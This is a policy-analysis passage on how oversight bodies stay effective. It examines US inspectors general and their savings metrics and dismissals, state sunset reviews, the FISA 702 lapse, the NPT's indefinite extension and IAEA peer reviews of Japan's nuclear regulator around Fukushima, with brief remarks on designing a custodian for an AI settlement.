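In 1976 Congress gave the health and education department an inspector general, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement there. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the idea to twelve bodies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), 70 inspectors general now work under that act or similar laws. The president appoints half of them with the Senate's consent, including the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and agency heads appoint the rest. Only two of the 70 have fixed terms.

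An inspector general can open an audit or investigation without permission, and the agency's head can stop it only in some cases involving national security. The inspector can read the agency's records, subpoena documents and hire staff independently. Twice a year the inspector sends a report to the agency's head, who has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may add comments but not change it. If the inspector reports an especially serious problem, the head must forward that report within seven days.

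Inspectors general cannot order an agency to reverse a decision, change a rule or discipline anyone. They make recommendations and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. They are also supposed to stay out of running programmes so that they never audit their own work. The Congressional Research Service warns that this separation could weaken as recent administrations ask inspectors to help design anti-fraud systems that they may later have to criticise.

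The president can dismiss any presidentially appointed inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice. Since 2022 the notice has had to include a substantive reason. If a board or commission appoints the inspector general, two-thirds of its members must agree to a dismissal.

### What the savings figures count

The inspectors' joint body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), adds up their results each year. Its *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) lists $65.6 billion in potential savings. The offices cost about $3.9 billion, so CIGIE reports a return of roughly $17 for every dollar spent.

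| Figure for fiscal 2025 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Funds to be put to better use | $22.9 billion | Money that agencies could use better if they followed the auditors' advice |
| Questioned costs | $22.1 billion | Past spending that auditors challenged |
| Investigative receivables and recoveries | $20.6 billion | Fines, restitution and settlements, plus voluntary repayments |
| Successful prosecutions | 3,957 | Convictions in any court, including state and foreign ones, and agreements that let a defendant avoid trial |

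The first two rows make up more than two-thirds of the savings, and they include sums from auditors' recommendations that agencies rejected. For example, the agriculture department's inspector general challenged $548 million in grants for farm and food workers because the department could not show how it had ensured the money went to authorised uses, though much of it may have reached the workers as Congress intended.

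The third row is more reliable, and alone gives a return of about $5 per dollar. But it includes court-ordered payments that may never be made if the fraudster has spent the money. Inspectors general also share many cases with other police and prosecutors, and the $3.9 billion excludes those agencies' costs.

The totals depend heavily on how much there is to find. CIGIE's tables imply that potential savings rose from about $41 billion in 2019 to $93 billion in 2023, while successful prosecutions fell from 5,644 to 4,318. The rise is more likely due to pandemic relief than to a sudden improvement in auditing. CIGIE's *Inspectors General Focus on Government Efficiency* (2025) lists $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic unemployment payments as a single item.

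The tables also contain what looks like a misplaced decimal point, which turns $21.1 billion for 2018 into $21.1 million and makes one of the ten-year totals about $21 billion too low.

### Why savings say little about the mission

Suppose the inspector general's office at a nuclear regulator costs $15 million a year. If its auditors find $30 million in padded contracts, the office returns $2 for every dollar spent. A finding that reactor inspectors have stopped checking a type of valve would reveal mission drift, which the contract finding does not, but it would return nothing, and the remedy would cost money.

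The return can also rise even if the inspector's work has not improved, because the agency has become more wasteful or because the government has cut the inspector's budget while old court cases are still bringing in money. An inspector whose reputation depends on savings also has a reason to audit grants and contracts instead of safety work, as Tirole's model of officials with two tasks predicts.

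According to the Congressional Research Service, the Project On Government Oversight has criticised the statutory measures on similar grounds. The Project also objects that when inspectors general review each other's offices, they check whether the work complied with auditing standards, not whether it did any good. Some audits do examine results. In 2018 the labor department's inspector general found that Job Corps, a training programme for young people, could not show that it had helped them find suitable jobs.

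GAO, Congress's audit office, counts nonfinancial benefits separately from financial ones. It recorded 1,295 nonfinancial benefits in fiscal 2025, in areas that include public safety, according to HSToday's *GAO Releases 2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. This is better than measuring money alone, although a simple count gives a clearer form the same weight as a safer reactor.

### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

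A 2002 investigation of the NRC shows what an inspector general can contribute at a safety regulator. In August 2001 the NRC became concerned about cracks in the lids of some reactors and wanted the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

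In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to contain the high-pressure water.

That December, the NRC's inspector general reported that staff had decided to wait largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also said that staff had in effect demanded proof that the reactor was dangerous, when the rules required reasonable assurance that it was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this serious charge of drift toward the industry's interests and maintained that staff had decided on safety grounds.

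Later findings partly supported each side. GAO concluded in 2004 that the risk estimate behind the decision was flawed. But FirstEnergy had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements. The plant stayed closed until March 2004, and the NRC ordered tougher inspections of reactor lids nationwide.

It is hard to credit the inspector general with those reforms, because the NRC's own task force had delivered its recommendations before the inspector reported, and the hole in the lid was reason enough to act. The inspector's distinct contribution was to examine the regulator's motives, which the regulator was unlikely to do itself. But the investigation came after the near-accident, so it is evidence that an inspector can expose drift, not that one can prevent it. The investigation would also have added nothing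 to a total of potential savings.

### Open recommendations and empty posts

The share of recommendations that agencies carry out would be a better measure than savings, but CIGIE's annual tables do not include it. In early 2025 CIGIE counted more than 13,000 open recommendations. That count means little without the total number of recommendations made and the age and importance of the open ones.

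GAO reports that agencies have carried out about 77 percent of the recommendations it made on duplication and cost savings from 2011 to 2026, according to FedScoop. Such a percentage can mislead, because auditors can raise it by recommending only easy changes. Reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals faced a similar conflict of interest when their findings also determined the board's accuracy score. A guardian body could avoid some of this problem by publishing how long each safety recommendation has been open and why.

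Researchers could also compare offices under permanent and acting inspectors general. Critics argue that an acting inspector who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who fill it. Some inspectors and their staff disagreed in a 2018 GAO survey cited by the Congressional Research Service. They said that acting inspectors have the same powers as permanent ones and are usually career officials who value independence.

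The survey is weak evidence, since people who had softened their reports would be unlikely to admit it. A stronger test would count how many of the same office's reports criticised the agency's leaders before, during and after a vacancy. The results could still mislead, because a president may leave a post empty at the agencies where criticism would be most unwelcome.

### The dismissals of January 2025

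On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general, by the Congressional Research Service's count, in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". He gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons that the law required.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued for reinstatement and back pay. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that Judge Ana Reyes concluded in September 2025 that the president had almost certainly broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. If she had, he could have given proper notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, and she held that losing those 30 days was not an irreparable injury. She paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, and in July 2026 told both sides to prepare for a final ruling.

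The ruling shows that a notice rule gives little protection to an official whom the president may dismiss for any reason. The rule can force the president to explain a dismissal and give Congress time to object, but if Congress does nothing, the official still loses the job.

All 18 were presidential appointees. The usual argument is that these inspectors are more independent than those chosen by agency heads, because someone outside the agency appoints them. That makes sense when the threat to their independence comes from the agency head. If it comes from the president, an inspector who answers to a board may be safer, unless the president can also replace the board.

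### The joint council's money

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains inspectors' staff, recommends candidates for vacant posts and runs a website that publishes inspectors' reports. Most of its money comes from its members, who each contribute 0.4 percent of their budgets. This funding is not fully insulated from the White House, whose budget office has to release it. In September 2025 the budget office refused, and the council shut down for over a month. The shutdown took the website offline, along with several offices' own sites and the pages where the public could report fraud. The budget office released funds in November.

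In September 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would abolish the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) and give the White House authority to oversee inspectors general, according to *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026), a statement by American Oversight, an advocacy group that opposes the bill.

Supporters of a House Republican bill to abolish the inspectors general's council have a legitimate complaint about how it investigates inspectors accused of misconduct. They cite a GAO finding that the council often missed requirements in these investigations (Newhouse 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). In fiscal 2025 its integrity committee received 4,178 communications, which led to 119 cases, and completed four investigations. Many of the communications were duplicates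 or outside the committee's powers, so these numbers do not prove neglect. Moving the investigations to the White House would put inspectors under the supervision of people whose policies they investigate.

### How the offices' output changed

The dismissals had little visible effect on the results in CIGIE's report for fiscal year 2025, although about two-thirds of that year came after them. Potential savings fell from the $71.1 billion that MeriTalk reported for 2024, but prosecutions and recoveries both rose. Investigations take years, so many of those prosecutions and recoveries probably came from cases that the dismissed inspectors had opened.

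Later data show a decline in output and staffing. *Oversight diminished* (2026) examines the offices in Cabinet departments. It was published by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group that has criticised the administration's treatment of inspectors. In the six months to March 2026, the offices issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. By May their staff was 19 percent smaller than in December 2024. Congress had on average declined to cut their funding, so protecting their budgets did not prevent the staff losses.

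Some of the drop in reports has another explanation. A 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of those six months, and the years used for comparison include the surge of pandemic fraud. Neither easily explains why the offices that lost the most staff also had the largest falls in investigative reports:

| Department | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
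| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

Three offices are too few to establish a pattern, but the Partnership for Public Service offers a plausible reason why there might be one. Inspectors can choose whether to open most investigations, so an office short of staff will probably cut those first.

### What the reports leave out

A count of reports also misses changes in their subjects. CBPP (2025), a left-leaning research institute, found that few inspectors general had published investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months.

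NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* describes large differences between offices. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the veterans' secretary before Trump made her the department's inspector general. She ended the office's early public warnings about urgent problems after the secretary's staff complained about them, according to two people familiar with the decision. Drafts that NOTUS obtained show that she also cut sections of a report on how a loss of primary care doctors had affected the department's health system. Employees said she told them the material was outside the report's scope. Mason says the warnings were burdensome and had little effect, and that she alone makes the final decisions.

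René Rocque, the education department's acting inspector general, complained to the secretary about "unreasonable denials and delays" in getting information, and lost the post shortly afterwards. The homeland security department's inspector general reported that the department had delayed or refused requests more than 20 times in six months.

Much of this account comes from unnamed employees, who may dislike their new leaders for other reasons. The drafts and the published complaints about access are better evidence. They suggest that an inspector's formal status is a poor guide to independence, since Rocque was only an acting inspector and the Senate had confirmed Mason. Rocque's removal also supports the critics' point that acting inspectors are easy to replace.

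Researchers could score inspectors general by their conduct, much as Gilardi and Maggetti suggest scoring regulators. They could record how often an agency refuses access, how often a report changes after the agency sees it, and whether the inspector previously worked for the agency's leaders. Inspectors appointed by agency heads would be a useful comparison group for those affected by the January dismissals, although both groups may have had staff cuts.

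### The United Nations' inspector

The United Nations General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services in 1994 to audit and investigate the organisation. The Secretary-General, who runs the organisation, chooses the office's head after consulting member states, but the General Assembly must approve the choice. The head serves a single five-year term, and the Secretary-General can dismiss them only for cause and with the assembly's approval.

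Under these rules, no single official could carry out a mass dismissal like the one in January 2025, and the head cannot serve a second term. But the Secretary-General can still put pressure on the office. Inga-Britt Ahlenius, who led it from 2005 to 2010, accused Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon in a long memo when she left of undermining the office's independence, partly by blocking her choice of chief investigator. Ban's officials replied that she had not followed the rules on considering women for the job.

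The American act would probably have prevented that dispute, because it lets inspectors general hire their own staff. The founders of an AI custodian could combine that power with the UN's single term and require the member states' approval for any dismissal.

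## Performance records of sunset and renewal clauses

A sunset clause forces politicians to decide whether an agency should continue, whereas they can ignore an inspector general's report. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, told President Roosevelt that every agency should close within ten years, before the industry it regulated could capture it. McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002) says Roosevelt laughed and did nothing. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the public interest group Common Cause, and Texas followed in 1977.

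### The Texas cycle

Texas law gives most state agencies an end date, usually twelve years after their last renewal. The schedule in the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) covers 134 bodies, about 22 of which come up for review in each two-year cycle. The commission has ten legislators, two members of the public, and a staff of about 30.

The agency first submits a self-evaluation that lists its problems. Commission staff then review the agency for three to eight months, interviewing employees and policymakers and taking confidential comments from the public. After they publish their report, the agency responds at a public hearing where anyone may testify. About a month later, the commission votes on each recommendation, including whether to abolish the agency.

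The commission's decisions go into a bill, which the legislature can amend, pass or reject like any other. An agency that is not renewed keeps its full powers for one more year while it winds down. The Texas Department of State Health Services submitted its self-evaluation in September 2025. The commission's staff published their report on 6 November 2026, and legislators will consider the case from January 2027.

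Several of the questions in a Sunset Advisory Commission review concern mission drift. Reviewers must ask how well the agency has achieved its mission, whether it does anything the law does not authorise and, if it is a regulator, whether its performance measures fit its goals. But the Commission does not consider requests for more money or staff during a review, so the process is a poor remedy for drift caused by underfunding.

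### What Texas counts

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives these totals:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Reviews since 1977 | 603 |
| Outright closures | 42 |
| Closures that moved or merged the agency's functions | 54 |
| Savings and extra revenue since 1985 | $1.1 billion |
| Return on each dollar spent on the commission | $17 |
| Share of recommendations to the legislature that became law since 2001 | 80% |

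About one review in six ended in some kind of closure, and one in fourteen in outright closure. An agency's work may continue after it closes. In 2025, for example, the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission end by declining to pass its renewal bill, but a separate law moved the lottery to another department.

The savings are largely forecasts. For the 2025 session, the commission expected net savings of $135 million over five years. It expected more than $147 million from a single change, quicker placement of prisoners in rehabilitation programmes, so it expected its other proposals together to cost more than they saved.

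The reported return has also fallen over time. McMurtry cites $42.50 per dollar for reviews up to 2001, and *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) cites about $27 for reviews up to 2009. If the underlying totals are comparable, reviews between those dates returned about $5.50 per dollar. Early reviews may have closed the agencies that were easiest to do without. As with inspectors general, though, savings are a poor measure of whether a guardian body still does its job.

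### The record in other states

By 1982, 36 states had passed sunset laws. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) credited them with stimulating legislators' interest in oversight, although Common Cause was judging its own idea. By 1990, 12 of those states had stopped using the sunset process. A survey by Richard Kearney, which McMurtry quotes, attributed this to the money and time the process required, lobbying by interest groups, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed.

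McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active sunset laws in 2002 and at least 13 that had repealed, suspended or stopped using theirs. Another 13 had never passed one, and the remaining six were hard to classify. Other counts differ because some include states that only put end dates in individual laws. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* notes that South Dakota suspended its process in 1979 and that Mississippi's Sunset Act ended in 1984.

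A sunset review can take several hundred to several thousand hours of work. Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states, mostly between 2005 and 2014, and found that 104 ended a board or law. Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104, largely because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, about 11 percent of reviews ended a board or law. Alaska, Arizona and Connecticut ended none in 38 reviews combined.

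Researchers disagree about whether sunset laws reduced spending. In *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, Waller (2009) concluded that they lowered state spending while services increased, and attributed this to closer oversight rather than closures. But Waller's simple comparison of states with and without the laws, quoted by Baugus and Bose, found no statistically significant difference. The evidence for a saving therefore depends on how well Waller's fuller analysis adjusted for other differences between the states.

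*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) makes a much larger claim, using state data from 1963 to 2022. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that output per person was about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, higher within ten years of a state's adopting a sunset law. The gains tapered off after about five years, and the estimate shrank meaningfully when the researchers left out states without a close match.

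The 27 percent figure is hard to believe. Texas's reported savings over four decades come to about $35 per resident, so the other economic benefits of closing bad agencies would have to be enormous to explain it. So many states adopted the laws within six years that few remained for comparison. The states that never adopted them included Michigan, New York and Massachusetts, while the adopters included fast-growing Texas, Florida and Arizona. The estimate may partly reflect the movement of people and industry to the south and west.

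*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states, found sunset provisions to be the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. That reduction is a success if the rules were obsolete, but the amount would also fall if a guardian body dropped necessary safety rules.

### Correcting an agency or threatening it

A review corrects a body's course when it finds a gap between the body's task and its conduct and changes something to close that gap. The 2023 review of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality came close to doing this. Sunset staff had described its commissioners as "reluctant regulators", in effect finding that they had drifted from their task. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Implementation of 2023 Sunset Recommendations* (2025), the legislature then raised the maximum penalties for harmful repeat offences and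 made the agency count violations of every severity when identifying repeat offenders. These changes strengthened the regulator's powers, but later enforcement records are needed to show whether the commissioners became less reluctant to use them.

Agencies can face closure for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as happened in Texas in 2017. The legislature ended its regular session without renewing several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors. Dan Patrick, who presided over the state senate, had held up a renewal bill to force action on unrelated legislation. *The Texas Sunset Review Process*, by the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, describes the missing renewals as the key reason the governor called a special session. The agencies survived, but nobody learned anything about their work from the threat of closure.

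The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favours smaller government, complains that interest groups use renewal bills to expand agencies because legislators feel obliged to pass them. It wants to end the bills' "must pass" status and have the sunset commission concentrate on closures. That would reduce one kind of bargaining but also discard most of what the reviews do, since few end in closure.

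Baugus and Bose expected to find legislators using sunset reviews mainly to extract donations and favours. They found only weak signs of this, such as partisan review committees in a few states, but they did not measure donations around review dates. They concluded instead that the reviews help legislatures, most of which meet part-time, pull agencies back from the governor's preferences toward those of the legislature.

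A sunset review corrects an agency only if the legislature still wants what the agency's founders wanted. If a new majority dislikes a safety regulator's mission, the review gives it a chance to bargain for weaker enforcement without openly changing the law. Waller and Quandt and Jones could not detect such a bargain because their data cover whole states. To detect one, researchers would need to compare an agency's inspections and penalties in the year before its end date with those in other years.

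### A surveillance power under repeated deadlines

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without a court order for each target. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies also collected messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and critics wanted officials to get a warrant before searching for the Americans' messages.

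Congress created the surveillance power in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an end date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines gave critics some leverage. In April 2024 a House amendment to require warrants failed in a 212–212 tie. Congress did tighten the rules on FBI searches and set the next deadline only two years away, but it also widened the range of companies required to help with the surveillance.

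The FISA 702 sunset did not lead to a renewal in 2026. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* gives the deadline as 30 April, which Congress later moved to 12 June. A week before the new deadline, Republicans who wanted changes helped block a renewal in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House then failed to pass a short extension before leaving for a recess.

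Part of the dispute over extending Section 702 was about an appointment. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), a statement from a privacy group, instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms.

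Surveillance continued after the lapse because a transition clause keeps existing court approvals and orders to companies valid until they expire. The court had approved the latest procedures on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. The Center also says that Yahoo refused to comply with an order during a similar gap in 2008, and the court ruled against the company. The clause prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it probably also made it easier for legislators to let the deadline pass.

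When the approval runs out, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) also describes a letter from two senior Republican senators urging the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". If the president issued such an order, the lapse could lead to surveillance with less outside control than the statute and the court provided.

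Bargaining resumed in November 2026, when intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to attach the restoration to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority took office. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the power, warned that a renewal in early 2027 would look very different. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the restoration in the defence bill.

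A scholar quoted in Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* argues that end dates entrench security powers instead of limiting them. This is plausible because doubtful legislators can more easily accept a new power that looks temporary, and agencies depend on it by the first renewal. Section 702's three long renewals fit the argument, though the 2026 lapse shows that renewal is not automatic.

### The treaty that lost its deadline

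Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, non-nuclear members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections, while five nuclear powers promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Several non-nuclear states were unwilling to bind themselves forever, so the treaty required a conference on its extension 25 years after it took effect in 1970. A majority at the conference could extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but could not choose to end it.

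In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, non-nuclear states got a stronger system of reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The goals included a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. Shortly before the conference, the nuclear powers had also given non-nuclear members new assurances against nuclear attack, most of them with exceptions.

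Governments adopted the test ban in September 1996, but it has never entered into force because the United States, China and other states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. Talks on another goal, a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs, never began, and the Middle East zone has not been created. After 1995, non-nuclear states could no longer make their consent to an extension conditional on progress toward these goals.

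That leverage had always been limited. Most members already favoured an indefinite extension, and the treaty's collapse would have hurt many non-nuclear states by freeing their neighbours to build weapons. Test-ban negotiations had also started in 1994. The deadline probably hastened concessions and led to some new promises, but it provided no way to enforce them.

The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provide a rough test of whether removing the treaty's expiry date in 1995 made agreement harder. Members agreed on a final document in 1975 and 1985 but not in 1980 or 1990. After the extension, they agreed on one in 2000 and 2010 but not in 2005, 2015 or 2022. The failure rate rose from two in four to three in five, which is far too small a change to attribute to the extension.

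Making the treaty permanent also protected its inspectors. Most members' inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency last only as long as the member remains in the treaty. If the treaty had lapsed, the inspectors would have lost much of their legal basis for entering nuclear sites, which would have helped any state with a secret weapons programme.

### Who gains when nobody acts

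Much of the American evidence comes from occupational licensing boards, where the threat of closure works differently than it does for safety regulators. Licensed professionals often want their board to survive because it keeps out competitors, so they have a reason to accept reforms. By contrast, a company that dislikes safety inspections gains if its regulator lapses, so it can demand gentler enforcement in exchange for supporting renewal.

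Legislators have found several ways to require a review without giving opponents this advantage:

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory review without expiry | The body continues unchanged | Politicians can ignore the findings |
| Expiry with a period of grace | The body or power continues for a limited time | There is less pressure to decide |
| Expiry of individual rules unless the agency certifies them | Rules lapse, but the agency can prevent it without a vote | The agency may certify rules it has barely examined |
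| Expiry of individual rules unless legislators renew them | Rules lapse even if the agency wants to keep them | Opponents can remove protections by delay |

Tennessee uses the last arrangement. Its administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*. The institute, which employs Quandt, calls Tennessee the clearest success among states where rules expire, but it measures success by economic output. If a guardian body used this arrangement, each safety rule would lapse if a renewal vote were missed.

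Georgia, Indiana and Kansas kept their evaluations after dropping automatic closure, according to McMurtry. Texas also reviews some bodies that are exempt from automatic closure, including its river authorities. In 2025 the commission directed four of them to improve their planning and contracting, much as it directs agencies that have an end date.

Texas could therefore help show whether the threat of closure adds anything to a review. *A Report on the Implementation of Sunset Advisory Commission Management Actions* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2024) checks documents for a selection of the changes that agencies and river authorities say they have completed. If river authorities, which have no end date, complete as many changes as comparable agencies that do, the threat is probably unnecessary. The comparison would have to allow for the difficulty of each change, because a new contracting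 policy is easier to adopt than a new approach to enforcement.

The founders of an AI settlement could make its custodian permanent and require an outside review every five years. To stop governments from ignoring the findings, the founders could let the reviewers' recommendations take effect after a year unless a majority of the parties voted against them. If the parties did nothing, the custodian would be reformed, whereas a sunset clause would close it. Any recommendation to reduce the custodian's powers should still need a vote in favour, or companies and governments that wanted a weaker custodian would concentrate on influencing the reviewers.

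## Case histories of outside peer review in nuclear safety

A compulsory review helps only if the reviewers notice drift and someone acts on their findings. Nuclear safety is a good field for checking both conditions because foreign experts have long reviewed national regulators. Japan's regulator received a largely favourable review less than four years before the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

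### How a review mission works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers its Integrated Regulatory Review Service to any member state that asks. A team of mostly senior regulators from other countries compares the host's nuclear laws and regulator with the IAEA's safety standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the report of the first such mission there, describes the service as a way for regulators to learn from each other, "neither an inspection nor an audit".

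Most of the work in a peer review happens before the team arrives. Japan's present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, describes in its annual report how it prepared for an IAEA mission in early 2026. It formally requested the mission in the fiscal year that began in April 2023. From January 2025 each division drafted answers to the IAEA's questions, and colleagues who knew the standards well checked the drafts. Managers then listed the weaknesses this had exposed and wrote an action plan. The team of 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff interviewed officials and watched inspectors at work. The visit ended on 6 February and the IAEA sent its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026).

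The team makes recommendations where the country falls short of the standards and suggestions where it meets them but could do better. It also notes good practices. A few years later, a follow-up team checks what the host has done. Some of the benefit may come from the host's own preparation. In Italy, ISPRA, the institute then responsible for nuclear safety, had found areas to improve and written its action plan before any foreign reviewers arrived (ISPRA 2016).

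Most countries invite these missions voluntarily. The European Union first made outside review compulsory in a 2009 directive, which required one at least every ten years. After Fukushima it kept that duty and added two more through the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014), so member states now have three:

| When | What a member state must do | What happens to the results |
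|---|---|---|
| At least every 10 years | Assess its own regulator and laws, and invite an international review of "relevant segments" of them | The state reports them to the other members and the European Commission |
| At least every 6 years, from 2017 | Assess one safety topic at its nuclear sites and invite all other members to review the assessment | The state follows up the findings, and the reports are public |
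| After an accident that calls for protective measures outside the site | Invite an international review without undue delay | The directive sets no rule |

European governments can choose who carries out the ten-yearly review, and NucNet's *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* reports that the IAEA's missions have become their "preferred choice". The directive does not expressly oblige a government to publish that review or follow its advice. The rules for the topical reviews are stricter. The first topical review, in 2017 and 2018, covered the ageing of reactors. Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, describes the follow-up as one of its key nuclear safety actions in the years after.

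### The 2007 mission to Japan

In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and the minister signed the reactor licences.

The IAEA's standards require a regulator to be effectively independent of any body that promotes nuclear technology. The team concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency, and noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. It suggested only that future legislation could make the independence clearer. The team's five priorities for improvement included NISA's overlap with a second safety body, its staffing and its relations with industry, but not its place in the ministry.

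Several facts in the report suggest otherwise. Many NISA officials were career staff of the ministry who expected to work in its other departments, and government rules required staff to change posts every two or three years. In its chapter on staffing, the team treated this rotation as a threat to expertise and did not discuss whether officials would be strict with an industry that their next department might be promoting.

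The team also found that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those its reactors were designed to withstand, because the authorities considered the plants safe enough already. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. This was the gap that mattered most in 2011, but the team only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. It was firmer about events at foreign plants, which had usually led to no countermeasures in Japan. It recommended that NISA use inspection and enforcement to make operators learn from them.

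### From the report to the accident

The review seems to have led to little change. While NISA still existed, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ) pointed out that the review had been limited in scope and that the government had not yet applied for a follow-up. According to the news report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who helped a later IAEA team, said that the 2007 mission had also raised problems with inspections and that Japan never acted on them.

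The missing follow-up was probably not decisive. Japan's next full mission came in 2016, and its follow-up came four years later, in 2020. With the same gap after the June 2007 mission, the reviewers would have returned in June 2011, three months after the accident.

Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC, 2012). Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission held 900 hours of hearings and found that relations between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture". Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* says the commission blamed the accident on long-standing collusion and concluded that it could and should have been avoided. The commission also criticised NISA for not sharing American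 measures, adopted after the attacks of September 2001, that might have helped the plant survive a loss of power. The 2007 team had seen a similar weakness in how Japan learned from abroad.

The two accounts of NISA could both be true, because a regulator can be domineering about paperwork and still give way on expensive safety improvements. Merton's goal displacement would look much like this. The 2007 team had the impression that NISA directed and overruled operators instead of listening to them, and called for more trust between them. A team visiting for six days would see that strictness more easily than the concessions.

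The IAEA's 2007 review was much softer on independence than the agency's advice after the accident. Japan could have carried out every suggestion in the review about independence and still kept NISA within the ministry. After the accident, though, some people remembered the review as a clear warning. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that the IAEA, which was now calling for independence "in all circumstances", had given the same advice four years earlier.

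The review failed both because the reviewers didn't recognise capture and because Japan neglected the problems they did recognise. Publishing reviews and following up on them can help only with the neglect. Capture is harder to recognise because reviewers compare a regulator with written standards, which makes them better at judging legal independence than actual independence. They could learn more by reading a sample of decisions in which the regulator's technical staff disagreed with the industry.

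### What later missions found

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the ministry. An IAEA team spent 12 days with the new regulator in January 2016 and found that it had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical skill (IAEA 2016). The team also urged the government to change the law to allow more flexible inspections (Claims Journal 2016).

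This time Japan acted on the reviewers' recommendations. Parliament amended the law in 2017, and when reviewers returned in January 2020, they found that inspectors could enter nuclear sites unannounced at any time, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Many of the other recommendations had also led to changes, although the new management system was unfinished.

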